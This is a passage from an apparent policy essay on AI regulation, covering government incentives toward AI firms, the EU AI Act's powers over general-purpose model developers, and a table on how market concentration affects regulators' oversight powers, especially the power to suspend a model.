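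A government can go easy on AI without owning it. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and the United States had no public frontier model to protect when it chose a voluntary accord. CAISI's published evaluations since 2025 have covered Chinese models, which are easier to obtain but also politically safer to criticise. Ownership would add a financial reason to the existing political one.

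### What a law could grant

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. These duties depend mainly on what a model can do, and they would apply regardless of how many developers there are.

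Other powers depend more on the market:

| Oversight power | Effect of having fewer companies | What a law could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading internal records and interviewing staff | Little, though a company with fewer rivals has less excuse for secrecy | Give inspectors access and punish them for leaks |
| Learning about incidents | None | Set a deadline for telling the authorities and anyone whose systems a model has entered |
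| Testing a model before release | None | Make the test compulsory and let the regulator delay the release |
| Publishing unwelcome findings | The company has more power to resist | Limit redactions to defined secrets, and let a public body see those too |
| Giving each developer enough attention | Easier | Charge developers fees that pay for more inspectors |
| Comparing developers | Harder | Require common tests, which help only if there are several developers |
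| Suspending a dangerous model | Harder, because users have nowhere else to go | Grant the power, which a regulator may not dare to use |

Of a regulator's powers, the power to suspend a model depends most on whether users have alternatives. If hospitals used only one model, suspending it would cause the kind of harm the regulator exists to prevent, and the company would know this when deciding how seriously to take a warning. A public model or a second private supplier would strengthen the regulator, provided that users could switch to it quickly. Apertus could fill that role for translation but not for agents, so a company supplying a frontier model for agents would have less to fear from a threat of suspension unless another private company could take over the work.
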